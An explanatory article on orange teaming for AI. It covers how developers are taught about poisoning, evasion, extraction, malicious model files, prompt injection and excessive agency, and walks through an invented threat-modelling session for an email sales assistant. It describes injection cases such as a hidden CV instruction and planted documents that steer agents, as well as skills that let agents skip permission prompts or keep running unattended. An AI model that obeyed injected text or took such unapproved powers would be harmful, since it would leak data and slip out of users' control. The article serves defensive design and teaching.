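# Orange teams for AI: teaching developers about AI vulnerabilities and designing for security before code is written

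## What an orange team is and where the idea came from

An orange team brings together people who know how to attack computer systems and people who build them, so that the builders learn how attacks work and design against them. The name comes from ordinary software security, where red teams attack, yellow teams build, and orange teams combine the two. It dates from 2017, and machine-learning researchers borrowed it in 2021. Despite the name, an orange team is a function, which an attacker can perform just by sitting in on a design meeting for an afternoon.

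Suppose a developer at a company draws the design for a customer-service chatbot on a whiteboard. The customer's browser keeps the conversation and sends all of it to the company's server with each new message, so the server doesn't have to store anything. The server passes the conversation to a language model, which writes the next reply. A colleague who breaks into systems for a living asks who controls the browser. The customer does, so a dishonest customer can edit the conversation before sending it and insert an earlier reply in which the chatbot agreed to a full refund. The model cannot reliably distinguish the forged reply from a real one, and may continue as though the company had made the promise. Before anyone writes code, the two of them redraw the design so that the server keeps its own copy of the conversation.

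The meeting is invented, but the weakness is known. Google Cloud advises developers never to assume that a chat history sent from the user's side is authentic. It recommends cryptographic signatures, which are codes that show whether anyone has altered a text.

### Design flaws, bugs and "secure by design"

The attacker at the whiteboard found a design flaw, which is a weakness in what a system is meant to do or how its parts connect. A design flaw remains even if the programmers write every line correctly. An implementation bug is a mistake that makes the code depart from a sound plan. If the company decides to sign its chat histories, for example, a programmer might write a check that rejects a wrong signature but accepts a message with no signature. A line or two of new code would fix that bug. Trusting the browser's copy in the first place is a design flaw, and there is no faulty line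 to correct because the code follows the plan.

AI systems are prone to flaws of this sort because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same input, with no built-in separation between them, as Harang (2024) explained in *Practical LLM Security* at the Black Hat security conference. Anyone who can supply part of the input can therefore influence the output. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text placed in the input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, and it can happen even when the code has no mistakes. Harang concluded that the model should always sit inside its own security boundary, which developers used to conventional software may not think to draw. According to NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, the consultancy's AI red teamers regularly find applications with severe vulnerabilities that result from combining AI with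 classical design patterns. This is the consultancy's account of its own casework and includes no count, so it shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

"Secure by design" means treating security as a requirement from the first design decision, alongside cost and performance, instead of adding protection to a finished product. Designers who work this way assume that someone will attack the system, so they give each part only the permissions it needs and keep a break-in to one part from giving access to the rest. For the chatbot, this might mean that the model can look up an order but cannot issue a refund, whatever appears in the conversation. A company can adopt the principle without an orange team, but its developers then have to guess what an attacker would try, and most of them have had no occasion to learn enough about attacks to guess well.

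A review held before any code is written can find only design flaws, because there are no bugs yet. An orange team's teaching can also help prevent bugs, because a developer who understands an attack may avoid both the design flaws and the coding mistakes that make it possible.

### Red, blue, yellow and the mixtures

Security departments had red and blue teams long before anyone proposed a third colour. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to test them, and a blue team defends them, which includes watching for intrusions and investigating those that succeed. Organisations often set the two against each other in the hope that both improve. In *Red, Blue and Purple Teams*, Dale (2020) called this approach imperfect because it usually neglects basic problems in how the teams work together. The usual remedy is purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders run an exercise together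 and the defenders learn which attacks they failed to notice.

None of these colours covers the people who write the software. Wright (2017) added them as a yellow team in *Orange is the New Purple*, a 25-minute talk at Black Hat that July. Combining yellow with red gives an orange team, and combining it with blue gives a green team, whose job is to build software that records enough for defenders to detect an attack and reconstruct it afterwards. April Wright was then a senior security and compliance manager at the American telecoms company Verizon and had worked on offensive, defensive and development teams.

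The talk began with a conflict of goals. On Wright's slides, builders want to get a correct product with few defects to market quickly, while security staff want software that is securely built, properly maintained and fully documented. Each side also has its own jargon. Developers hear about their mistakes late, from testers they hardly know, and fix them one at a time. A year later the South African technology outlet ITWeb summarised Wright's view that this happens because security is not a business priority, so "on-time" and "functional" come first.

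Wright's remedy was to develop what the slides call a "threat-mindset" in builders. They would get regular exposure to current attacks and easy access to the red team, and would learn to treat resistance to attack as part of what makes a program correct. Wright expected two results over time, fewer security bugs overall and fewer repeat bugs found by the red team. The second is the better test of whether teaching works. The total number of bugs found also depends on how much software a company ships and how hard its testers look, whereas a flaw that comes back after the same builders have seen it suggests that the teaching did not work. A company can measure this with a repeat-finding rate, which is how often testers find a kind of flaw that the same builders were already shown. When Wright gave the talk again at the DefCamp conference, the slides listed recurrence among the measures that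 a company should track.

Wright wrote that orange and green teams "do not need to be formal activities", but gave stricter advice about when developers should work with security staff. Company policy should require developers to involve security staff as early as possible, and each phase of a project should have its own checklist. In the design phase, developers draw diagrams of the network and of how data flows through the system, review them with security staff, and get approval before moving on. To persuade managers, Wright also includes a scale of costs in which a bug becomes far more expensive the later it is found. The slides contain no results from an organisation that had tried the arrangement.

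In 2018 Louis Cremen, a developer who had moved into security training, arranged the team colours into a wheel in an article for HackerNoon, a technology site. Red, blue and yellow are the primary colours, with purple, orange and green between them. A white team of managers and compliance staff sets the rules for everyone. Like Wright, Cremen did not expect the mixed teams to be full-time jobs. The article cites the security writer Daniel Miessler, who compared a purple team to a marriage counsellor who can help a couple communicate, but whom they should not need every time they talk.

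Cremen was more specific than Wright about when the attacker should join. Many software teams work in sprints, short fixed periods that each begin with a list of "user stories", which describe what a user should be able to do. An attacker who joins at the start of the sprint can add requirements written from the attacker's side, called "abuser stories" and misuse cases. The developers then know what they have to secure before they write any code. Cremen also suggested lunchtime sessions and a named contact on the red team. In time, developers who had learned enough would review their colleagues' code and help make architecture decisions.

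The idea rested on a claim about how developers learn. Developers in Cremen's courses did not respond well to a list of vulnerabilities, but they loved learning to think like an attacker and wanted to see how the attack tools worked. On this account, developers who are given a list of findings learn that work they thought was finished is wrong, so they change a line or two and return to their real job. Someone who understands an attack may recognise the same weakness in another project that no tester has looked at. The explanation is plausible and fits the aim of reducing repeated mistakes, but it is the impression of a trainer who enjoyed giving these courses, and developers' enthusiasm in class does not show that their software became safer. Wright and Cremen were both writing about ordinary software and did not mention AI.

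### The colours in machine learning

Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021), in *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*, applied the wheel to teams that train and deploy models. They gave a reason particular to the field. Modern models are so large that explaining each output is close to impossible without enormous computing resources, so a developer cannot simply inspect a model and see that it is safe. Someone has to measure its normal behaviour, attack it and defend it. The roles shift somewhat in the move from software to models:

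| Team | Ordinary software, 2017–2018 | Machine learning, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Designs and writes the software | Trains, builds and deploys the model |
| Red | Attacks the software to test it | Lists the attacks that work on the current model, including its data and deployment |
| Blue | Detects attacks and investigates them | Proposes defences, including the choice of datasets and architectures |
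| Orange (red and yellow) | Teaches builders to think like attackers | Educates developers, sets up new processes and creates robust design patterns |
| Green (blue and yellow) | Improves logging, detection and forensics | Builds defences into the model and its data, and judges the remaining risks before release |
| Purple (red and blue) | Uses attacks to improve detection | Turns attacks into defence strategies and a standard set of tests |

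People who assemble datasets or develop models may not be thinking about attacks at all. Someone planning to train a model on text from public websites, for instance, may never have heard of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data to make it behave as the attacker wants. An orange team teaches these people about such attacks and gives them design patterns, which are ready-made solutions they can reuse. Kalin and colleagues wrote that in a small organisation, one person who knows both development and adversarial machine learning could fill the role.

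In their division of labour, unlike Wright's and Cremen's, the orange team's knowledge reaches the design indirectly, through patterns that the green team applies. The paper describes six stages of a project, from strategy through design, development, testing and deployment to maintenance, and the text on those stages does not mention the orange team. In the design stage, the green team advises on datasets and architectures and works out the design with the yellow team. Cremen's attacker, by contrast, is present when the sprint begins. A ready-made pattern can deal with a known weakness, but an attacker found the chatbot's trust in the browser by looking at that particular drawing.

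According to the paper, protecting a model takes extra computing and staff time, and there is usually a trade-off between defence and performance. If a fix would push a model below its performance target, the team leaves the attack unfixed and reports it to a review board as a known risk. Repairs after release may also take a lot of work, since a security patch for a model can amount to a new model. This is a reason to act early, but the paper gives no figures to support it. The scheme is a proposal, and the paper reports no trial of it and no comparison with models built by a team organised in the usual way.

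No one appears to have done so since, either. Kalin (2022), in *Defense Against the Adversarial Arts*, a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, instead developed the green team into a repeatable evaluation for models already in production, when it is late to raise questions of design. The mixed colours have a modest place in ordinary security, and O'Reilly's *Secondary Colors*, a book chapter on careers, presents orange and green as roles that make builders more valuable. The name is rare in AI. AI QA Learning Library's *AI Red / Blue / Purple Team*, an anonymous set of notes for job interviews, defines the orange team as secure-design training for people who write prompts, plus threat-model templates for new agent capabilities. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as sending mail or running code.) The same notes advise candidates to expect questions only about red,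 blue and purple. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security* (Fabian, 2026), which describes how Google's red teams should prepare for attackers who use agents, mentions only red and blue.

### The same work under other names

Other colours have also changed their meaning. *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024) proposes "Chroma Teaming" for language models, which includes red, blue, green and purple teams but no orange, and describes green teaming as the study of cases where content that seems unsafe could do some good. OODA Loop's *‘Yellow Teams’ Are Defining the Future of AI Security* uses yellow for engineers who build both attack tools and defences. "Violet teaming", in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), combines red and blue work with attention to social benefit from the design stage on. Its timing is close to that of orange teaming, but its aims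 are much broader. A colour in a job title is therefore a poor guide to what people do, and it is more useful to ask whether someone who understands attacks talked to the builders while the design could still change.

By that test, much orange-team work goes by other names. Many companies have security champions, developers who take on extra responsibility for security within their own team, and Cremen thought the orange team was similar to that role. The whiteboard meeting is a form of design review and threat modelling, in which participants study a design, list what an attacker could target and how, and decide what to change. Trail of Bits, a security firm, sells assessments of a company's whole model-building process and courses on attacks, data provenance and how AI systems fail. Kalin, Noever and Ciolino also used the label MLSecOps for building security into machine-learning operations,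 and *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (Evans and Shorov, 2025), a guide for practitioners, still used it four years later.

Training is closest to the name's original purpose, though its audience varies. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* that in October 2026 the security company SpecterOps and OpenAI launched an eight-hour practical course on language models and agents, including threat modelling. The content would suit an orange team, but the course is for security practitioners, so developers designing a system benefit only if a practitioner passes on the material.

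AI red teaming can include some of this work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a working definition of it as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in collaboration with the developers. Developers who take part may learn much of what an orange team would teach them, but usually from a system they have already built.

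## What developers are taught about AI vulnerabilities

Governments have begun to describe what developers should be taught about attacks on AI. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles for organisations that build or run AI systems, and the first is about training. Organisations must include AI content in their security courses, review it regularly, and update it when serious new threats emerge. They must also tailor the training to each person's role. All staff must keep up with new attacks, for instance through bulletins and newsletters, and developers must learn secure coding and "system design techniques specific to AI development".

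The training principle covers design, so it goes further than an ordinary secure-coding course, which teaches programmers to avoid bugs and might not address a flaw like the chatbot's trust in the browser. Under the second principle, developers must also weigh the security risks when deciding whether to create an AI system. But the training principle does not require developers to meet anyone who attacks systems, so a company could satisfy it with an online course.

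The government commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. The guide uses four examples: a chatbot built on another company's language model, a fraud detector, a commercial language-model platform and a model that anyone can download. For the chatbot, engineers study secure coding and the weaknesses particular to AI, security chiefs study governance and incident response, and operations staff learn to maintain protections in a running system. Developers also learn threat modelling and red teaming. Large organisations should review their training material at least once a year. A small one can write coding standards that point to public guidelines and train its staff through code reviews and mentoring, which is a form of orange-team work if the mentor understands attacks.

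The code is voluntary, so its "shall" applies only to organisations that choose to follow it. The standards organisation ETSI published the code's requirements as a European technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 (*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025), and as a full European Standard, *EN 304 223* (2025), that December. The training requirements match the UK code's almost word for word. Before adopting the full standard, ETSI gathered comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to its *A world first* (2026).

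That article presents the standard as a help in meeting the EU's AI Act, but following the standard does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard brings that presumption once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Estonian standards body's catalogue lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223. Neither the code nor the standard by itself obliges any company to train its developers, though a customer could make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

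Sotiropoulos mostly refers readers to public lists of attacks for the content of courses. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes several, including a top ten for applications built on language models. The US standards agency NIST has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks arranged by tactic. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) explains that tactics are the attacker's goals and techniques are ways of reaching them. One early tactic is reconnaissance, and one technique for it is to read the papers and blog posts in which a company's researchers describe their models.

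Such lists help a teacher decide which attacks to cover, but a developer also needs to know which design decision makes an attack possible. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), is more useful for this because it arranges the risks by stage of development, from collecting data to building the application. Together, these materials cover six main classes of vulnerability.

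### Data poisoning

A model learns by adjusting internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples in its training data. Someone who can alter those examples may be able to alter what the model learns. An insider who labels images for an abuse detector could mark abusive ones as harmless. An outsider could put false information on public web pages that a company later collects. A model poisoned in this way may pass ordinary tests, because an attacker can plant behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

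The risk comes from the decision to train on data that the developer does not control, and it exists even if the sources are reputable. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes attackers who take over expired web addresses that still appear in public datasets. A page that was sound when the dataset was compiled may have different content when a developer downloads it. If the dataset's compilers recorded a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code that changes if the content changes, the developer can detect the substitution, but the hash cannot show whether the original page was false.

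Letting a model learn from its users' ratings creates another route for attack. Google warns that users could deliberately reward wrong answers. The UK code requires developers to repeat their checks on data whenever they revise a model in response to feedback. Developers could also store new ratings separately until someone has reviewed them, although this slows the model's improvement.

The code also requires developers to record where public training data came from and how they obtained it. A company that discovers poisoned data can use these records to work out which of its models were trained on it. The records do little to prevent poisoning, which developers are likely to discover only after training, if at all.

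### Inputs crafted to fool a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as honest and fraudulent payments. It relies on patterns that went with each category in its training data, which may differ from the ones a person would use. An attacker can therefore change an input slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though a person would see no important difference. Google's example is a stop sign that a model misreads because someone has put stickers on it. Security researchers call this evasion, and unlike poisoning, it leaves the model unchanged.

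The harm from evasion depends on what the designer lets the classifier decide. If a fraud detector's approval is enough to release any payment, a thief only has to get one fraudulent payment past it. The designer could instead hold large payments for a second check that uses different information, such as a call to the account holder.

Other decisions affect how easily an attacker can find the disguise. If the system returns an exact fraud score after each attempt, the fraudster can see whether each small change is helping. Developers can return only a yes or no and limit the number of attempts. Google also advises them to choose a model tested for the intended use. No test can cover every possible alteration, so even a better model still needs the second check.

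### Extraction of a model or its training data

An attacker who can see only a model's answers may still be able to copy the model or learn about its training data. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build an approximate copy. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them. An attacker may also be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which could reveal a diagnosis if the data came from patients with one disease.

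Extraction is easier when a developer offers unlimited queries. The UK code and Google's primer both recommend limiting how fast a user can query a model, and Google adds authentication so that each limit applies to a known account. These measures make extraction slower and more expensive, though an attacker with many accounts may still manage it. A model packaged inside a phone app is harder to protect because the attacker has the file. Google suggests encrypting the file, but the app has to decrypt the model to run it. A model on a server is easier to guard, but the app then needs a connection.

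Developers can best protect sensitive training data by removing it before training, because a model cannot reveal data it never received. For example, they can remove names and card numbers that the model doesn't need. Checking the outputs later is less reliable, and Google warns that software for detecting word-for-word repetition may not be enough. Users may also be able to extract the hidden instructions that developers put before a user's message, so developers should not put passwords there.

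### Unsafe model files and other borrowed parts

Developers often start from a model that someone else trained and run it with other people's software libraries. Google advises them to treat a downloaded model as a program. Some file formats store a model's weights together with instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries out those instructions when it opens the file. A malicious file can therefore run an attacker's code before the model produces any answers.

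Opening an unfamiliar model file is dangerous on a machine that also holds passwords, customer data or other models. A safer design uses a format that stores only weights, and opens unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. Isolation still matters while a team is converting its models to the safer format. Google mentions a scenario in which a single malicious model infects the whole environment during conversion to SafeTensors, one such format, and corrupts the other models.

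The UK code requires developers who share parts of a model to publish hashes of them. A matching hash shows that a file is the one the publisher released, but it does not show that the publisher was honest or trained the model on clean data. A model with a hidden trigger can have a safe format and a correct hash. The code therefore also requires developers to assess the AI-specific risks of each outside part they use and to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. An organisation that runs a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing.

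### Prompt injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack, and the resemblance has misled people with years of experience in web security. SQL is a language for writing database commands. If a website puts a visitor's text, such as a name, directly into one of these commands, the visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value, whatever it contains.

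A language model has no such gap, as Harang pointed out. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why in a December 2025 NCSC article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model takes the text so far and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It has no built-in way to treat some tokens as instructions and others as data. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that sentence as though it came from the recruiter. David C thinks there may never be a complete solution like the one for SQL.

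The article therefore recommends viewing a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but with a language model they should assume that the trick will sometimes work and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. They should then use ordinary code to enforce limits that hold regardless of what the model writes.

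David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading email from strangers could not send company files under this rule. The product loses some features as a result, and a company may find it no longer worth building. David C accepts this and writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

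Some defences lower the chance of a successful attack without ruling it out. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train the model to prioritise their own instructions. Filters that block known attack phrases are weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

Some teaching material could mislead developers. Google's primer describes prompt injection as "similar to SQL injections". This fairly describes the cause, but a developer might infer that prompt injection can be fixed as completely as SQL injection. Sotiropoulos suggests training chatbot engineers to reduce prompt injection with input validation, which means checking that an input has the expected form. Validation works well for a date or an order number, but it cannot do much with a customer's complaint, which has no fixed form and might legitimately contain a request.

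### Agents with too much authority

What an attacker gains from a prompt injection depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead its reader, but an agent connected to a database may be able to delete records. Giving a model more power to act than its task requires is usually called excessive agency. It can do damage even without an attacker, because an agent may misread an ordinary request and act on the mistake.

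*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University in which students examine this flaw in code. They start with an agent that answers questions about a database and can run any SQL command the model writes, and they find that a user can make it delete data. In a second version, the agent's only tool performs one fixed lookup and accepts only a username made of letters and digits. An attacker may still manipulate the model, but the model has no tool for deleting anything. Validation works here because it only has to check a username against a simple rule, rather than judge a whole conversation.

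The second version still has a design flaw. Its tool looks up the stored hash of a user's password, but the published code doesn't check who is asking. Anyone who can talk to the agent can request any user's hash and try to work out the password from it. The exercise teaches students to limit what an agent does, but a design reviewer thinking like an attacker would probably also ask who is allowed to use it.

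In another exercise, an agent has one tool that searches documents and another that runs commands. Nothing checks the text that passes from the first to the second, so a planted document can lead the agent to run an attacker's command even when the user's question is harmless. A reviewer could find this flaw on a diagram of the system by marking the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The designers could then replace the command tool with a few fixed operations, or withhold it from any agent that reads outside documents.

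Agents also acquire authority through add-ons called skills, which combine written instructions, settings and sometimes a small program. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, built three for a class at the University of Washington Tacoma. Each is useful, and each gives the agent a power that the user may not notice:

- The first saves reminders about assignments by adding them to the agent's own instructions, where they can change its behaviour in later sessions. A student could have it save them in a separate file.
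- The second stops the agent from asking permission for each step of routine maintenance, so the agent decides which actions count as routine. The remedy is a list of the actions it may take without asking.
- The third keeps the agent running after the user has stopped work, with continued access to the user's notes. A student could make this optional and give it an end date.

The small program in each skill is harmless, so a student who reviews only the code finds nothing wrong. Wen and colleagues observed that students needed guidance to look beyond the code to what they were authorising the agent to do. This is the distinction between a bug and a design flaw, which even students on security courses seem not to apply to agents unprompted.

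The UK code covers the same topics in general terms. An AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and developers must manage the risk of features they don't use, such as a model's ability to read images in a text-only product.

### Lectures, practice systems and games

A lecture can cover all six classes in a morning, and it may be enough for staff who only need to recognise and report threats. But it gives developers no practice in finding weaknesses, so most technical courses add exercises. In an attack lab, students break into a system that the teacher has deliberately made vulnerable. AI Goat, a free practice system from the security company Orca, recreates a flawed AI application on Amazon's cloud, with weaknesses based on OWASP's list of machine-learning risks. Orca intends it for AI engineers as well as security staff. Developers can attack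 it safely and see how a misconfigured setting exposes a secret.

Some labs are capture-the-flag contests, in which students attack a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, built two such challenges around poisoning training data. They surveyed students at Carnegie Mellon University and found that the format interested them. As with Cremen's courses, this interest doesn't show that students will design safer systems.

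An attack lab also only partly prepares students for design work. Someone else has already designed the system and planted the weakness, and students know there is something to find. When developers design a system, they have to decide whether a normal-looking arrangement is dangerous and what they are willing to give up to change it.

The Tacoma class gives students practice at this kind of decision over two sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. For each skill, students work out what it is for, what it allows the agent to do and how that could hurt the user. They then decide whether to approve it, require changes or reject it. Because the skills are useful, students cannot reject everything. They write down a first answer before running an automatic scanner, so that they have to think before seeing its result. They then reconsider their answers and compare their decisions in small groups. Eleven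 of the 22 students answered surveys before and after the class, and their self-rated confidence rose, but the surveys did not test whether they made better decisions.

Card games are a cheaper way to practise on a real design. In Elevation of Privilege, which Microsoft released in 2010, a team starts with a diagram of its own system. Each card describes a type of threat, and a player scores by explaining how it could apply to the diagram. The game needs no vulnerable software or cloud account, and it can produce a list of real problems to fix. But a card helps only if a player can connect it to the diagram, which is easier when a player has experience attacking systems. The original deck is also older than today's language models, so an AI team has to add its own cards for attacks such as prompt injection.

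### How much time goes to attack and how much to design

Published syllabuses give a rough idea of the balance, though a lab with "attack" in its title may end with a repair. These four courses are examples, so they cannot show what is typical of the market:

| Course | Audience | Length | Attack | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2023 | Security professionals | 2 days | Five modules named after types of attack | No module named for design |
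| SANS SEC545 | Mainly security engineers | 5 days | Eight of 19 named labs | One threat-modelling lab, on day four |
| Black Duck | Developers, architects and security staff | 8 hours | Labs on penetration testing | Labs on threat modelling |
| AI Whiteboard Hacking, 2026 | AI and software engineers, architects and security staff | 3 days | Closing contest between attackers and defenders | Threat modelling throughout, starting with a system diagram |

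NVIDIA's course at the 2023 Black Hat conference came closest to pure attack training. Its modules covered evasion, extraction, poisoning and two ways of recovering private information from a model, then applied all of these to language models. NVIDIA hoped that attendees would go on to design suitable protections, but the module list includes nothing on how to design them.

*SEC545*, from the large security-training company SANS, is more recent and covers far more of a modern AI system, including agents and model deployment. SANS describes it as a course for defenders, but eight of the labs have titles about attacking or compromising something. Others deal with protecting a system or using particular tools. Only one is about threat modelling, and it comes near the end of the course, after students have built and attacked most of the system. On the last day, students find and fix weaknesses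 in what they built. This is good practice in repair, but a developer would still leave with little experience of examining a design before it is built.

The two courses whose audience includes people who build software give more attention to design. In a single day of labs, students in Black Duck's *Principles of AI/ML Security* carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) and make threat models, including one for a language model that searches documents. Two of the course's four learning objectives concern threat modelling.

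AI Whiteboard Hacking, which was on the programme of OWASP's June 2026 conference in Vienna, goes further. On the first day, participants draw a map of the parts of an AI assistant, as the developer and attacker did at the whiteboard. On the third, they attack and defend a rogue AI research assistant. The same trainer's company also teaches threat modelling for software in general. OWASP (2026) lists exercises as 70% of the time in a November 2026 version of a threat-modelling course that covers language models among other systems.

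Other recent outlines put design somewhere in between. Givre's *What to Expect from GTK Cyber at Black Hat USA 2026* describes a four-day course with one day on theory, one on attacks and one on system architecture and defence. In DEF CON's *AI SecureOps*, a single module with one lab covers threat modelling and trust boundaries alongside case studies and lists of attacks.

In these examples, the balance seems to depend on who the course is for, with security staff getting more practice at attacking and people who build software getting more at design. Developers sent on a course for security staff will therefore probably learn a lot about attacks but get little practice in using that knowledge to change a plan. They could get that practice by reviewing one of their own designs with a colleague from the red team. They may also need to learn topics that the course left out. As David C noted,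 many courses for developers of AI systems include prompt injection, but some still do not.

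## A design session worked through before any code is written

Developers who know how the attacks work can apply that knowledge in a threat-modelling session. The group usually starts with a data flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that interact with the product, its internal processes, its data stores and the data that moves between them. The participants then ask what could go wrong at each point in the diagram. Many use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

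The session and company below are invented for illustration. A pump manufacturer wants an assistant for its sales staff that can read incoming mail, search company files and send mail. A salesperson might ask it to summarise the morning's messages, or to tell a customer when an order will arrive. Before anyone writes code, two developers, the sales manager and a member of the red team meet at a whiteboard.

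### What the assistant must protect

*Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, sorts most security requirements into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only the right people can read information such as customers' prices, pump designs and staff records. Integrity means only the right people can create or change information. The main worry here is that an email might go out under a salesperson's name when that salesperson doesn't want to send it. Availability means the system keeps working, even if someone floods it with long emails.

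One developer proposes a requirement that the model must ignore malicious instructions, but nobody can guarantee that. According to the textbook chapter, developers cannot ensure many security properties at the level of the model, so the group instead requires that the whole system never let an incoming email cause company information to leave the firm without a salesperson's approval. The developers can try to meet this requirement with ordinary code around the model, even if the model follows a malicious instruction.

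### Data flows and trust boundaries

The developers then describe their first design as a series of flows:

1. A customer, or anyone else, sends an email to a salesperson's inbox.
2. The salesperson types a request to the assistant.
3. The assistant puts the request and the relevant emails into a language model's input.
4. The model writes a search, the assistant runs it on the company's files, and the results go into the same input.
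5. The model writes an email and the assistant sends it.

Next, the group marks the trust boundaries. Strangers' emails cross one when they enter the same input as the salesperson's request, which makes prompt injection possible. The model's text crosses another when the assistant sends it, because text that a stranger may have influenced then goes out in the company's name.

The file search has two boundaries that are easier to miss. The developers had planned to give the assistant an account that can open every file, so a salesperson's request could reach the personnel records. The red-teamer also asks where the documents in the shared sales folder come from, and the sales manager explains that staff save customers' attachments there. Neither developer knew this, and it means that a search of the company's own files can bring in text from outside the company.

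### Misuse cases

Wright explained misuse cases with a pair of examples. In the ordinary use case, an administrator needs to change another user's password. In the matching misuse case, someone who isn't an administrator tries to do the same. The first test passes if the administrator succeeds, and the second passes if the other person fails. A team that writes only the use case may build a password page that works for administrators and never check whether other users can change someone else's password too.

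The group writes three misuse cases for the assistant:

- **The leak.** "As an outsider, I want my email to make the assistant send me another customer's prices." The outsider must receive nothing that a salesperson has not approved.
- **The false request.** "As an outsider, I want the assistant to ask someone in accounts to pay my invoice." Nobody in accounts may receive a message that the salesperson did not approve.
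- **The salary search.** "As a salesperson, I want the assistant to find out what my manager earns." The assistant must not show users anything from a file that they could not open themselves.

The group ranks the threats by how much harm each could do and how many people could attempt it. Teams often use likelihood as well as harm, but the likelihood of a prompt injection is hard to estimate when an attacker can keep rewording it. The group therefore assumes that an injection will sometimes work, as David C of the NCSC advised. The leak comes first because anyone with an email address could attempt it and the company cannot take back a leaked price list. The false request is next, since the accounts department does its own checks before it pays anyone. The salary search comes last because only staff could attempt it, but the developers will still deal with it in the first version because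 it takes no skill and is simple to prevent.

The group found these cases by asking what an attacker would want, and they might have missed them with a published checklist. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods meant for AI to a real company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications. Two of the methods identified prompt injection. None identified weaknesses in outside software and models, or excessive agency, the main flaw in the sales assistant. The study covered one system, and the researchers had to use their judgment to match threats to OWASP's categories.

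Seven of that company's developers read a report on the results. They gave the highest rating to ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three methods with its own software tool. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To use such a method regularly, the developers wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to the system where they already track their work.

### Splitting the assistant

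The assistant in the first design processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside world. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or some other reliable check.

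Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message tricks into forwarding the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or restrict whom it can write to without approval. The pump company's sales staff need to hear from new customers and look up information in company files, so the group is left with restricting what the assistant can send. The group also wants to keep text from unknown senders away from the files as far as possible.

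Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns:

- **Action-selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
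- **Plan-then-execute:** the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no, and another component combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM:** a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model with tools handles the results under labels, without seeing what they contain.
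- **Code-then-execute:** the model writes a program for the task in advance, and the program handles the data.
- **Context minimisation:** the system removes the user's words from the input once it has acted on them, so they cannot influence the reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought that a fixed plan or a dual LLM would make an email assistant only slightly less useful in most cases, because a stranger's email should not determine the assistant's actions anyway. But neither would fully prevent the leak. If the salesperson says "answer this customer", the fixed plan is to read the email, search the files and reply. Hidden text in the email cannot add a step, but it might change what the assistant searches for and puts in the reply. A quarantined model could also write a draft containing whatever the attacker wants, including a message aimed at its recipient.

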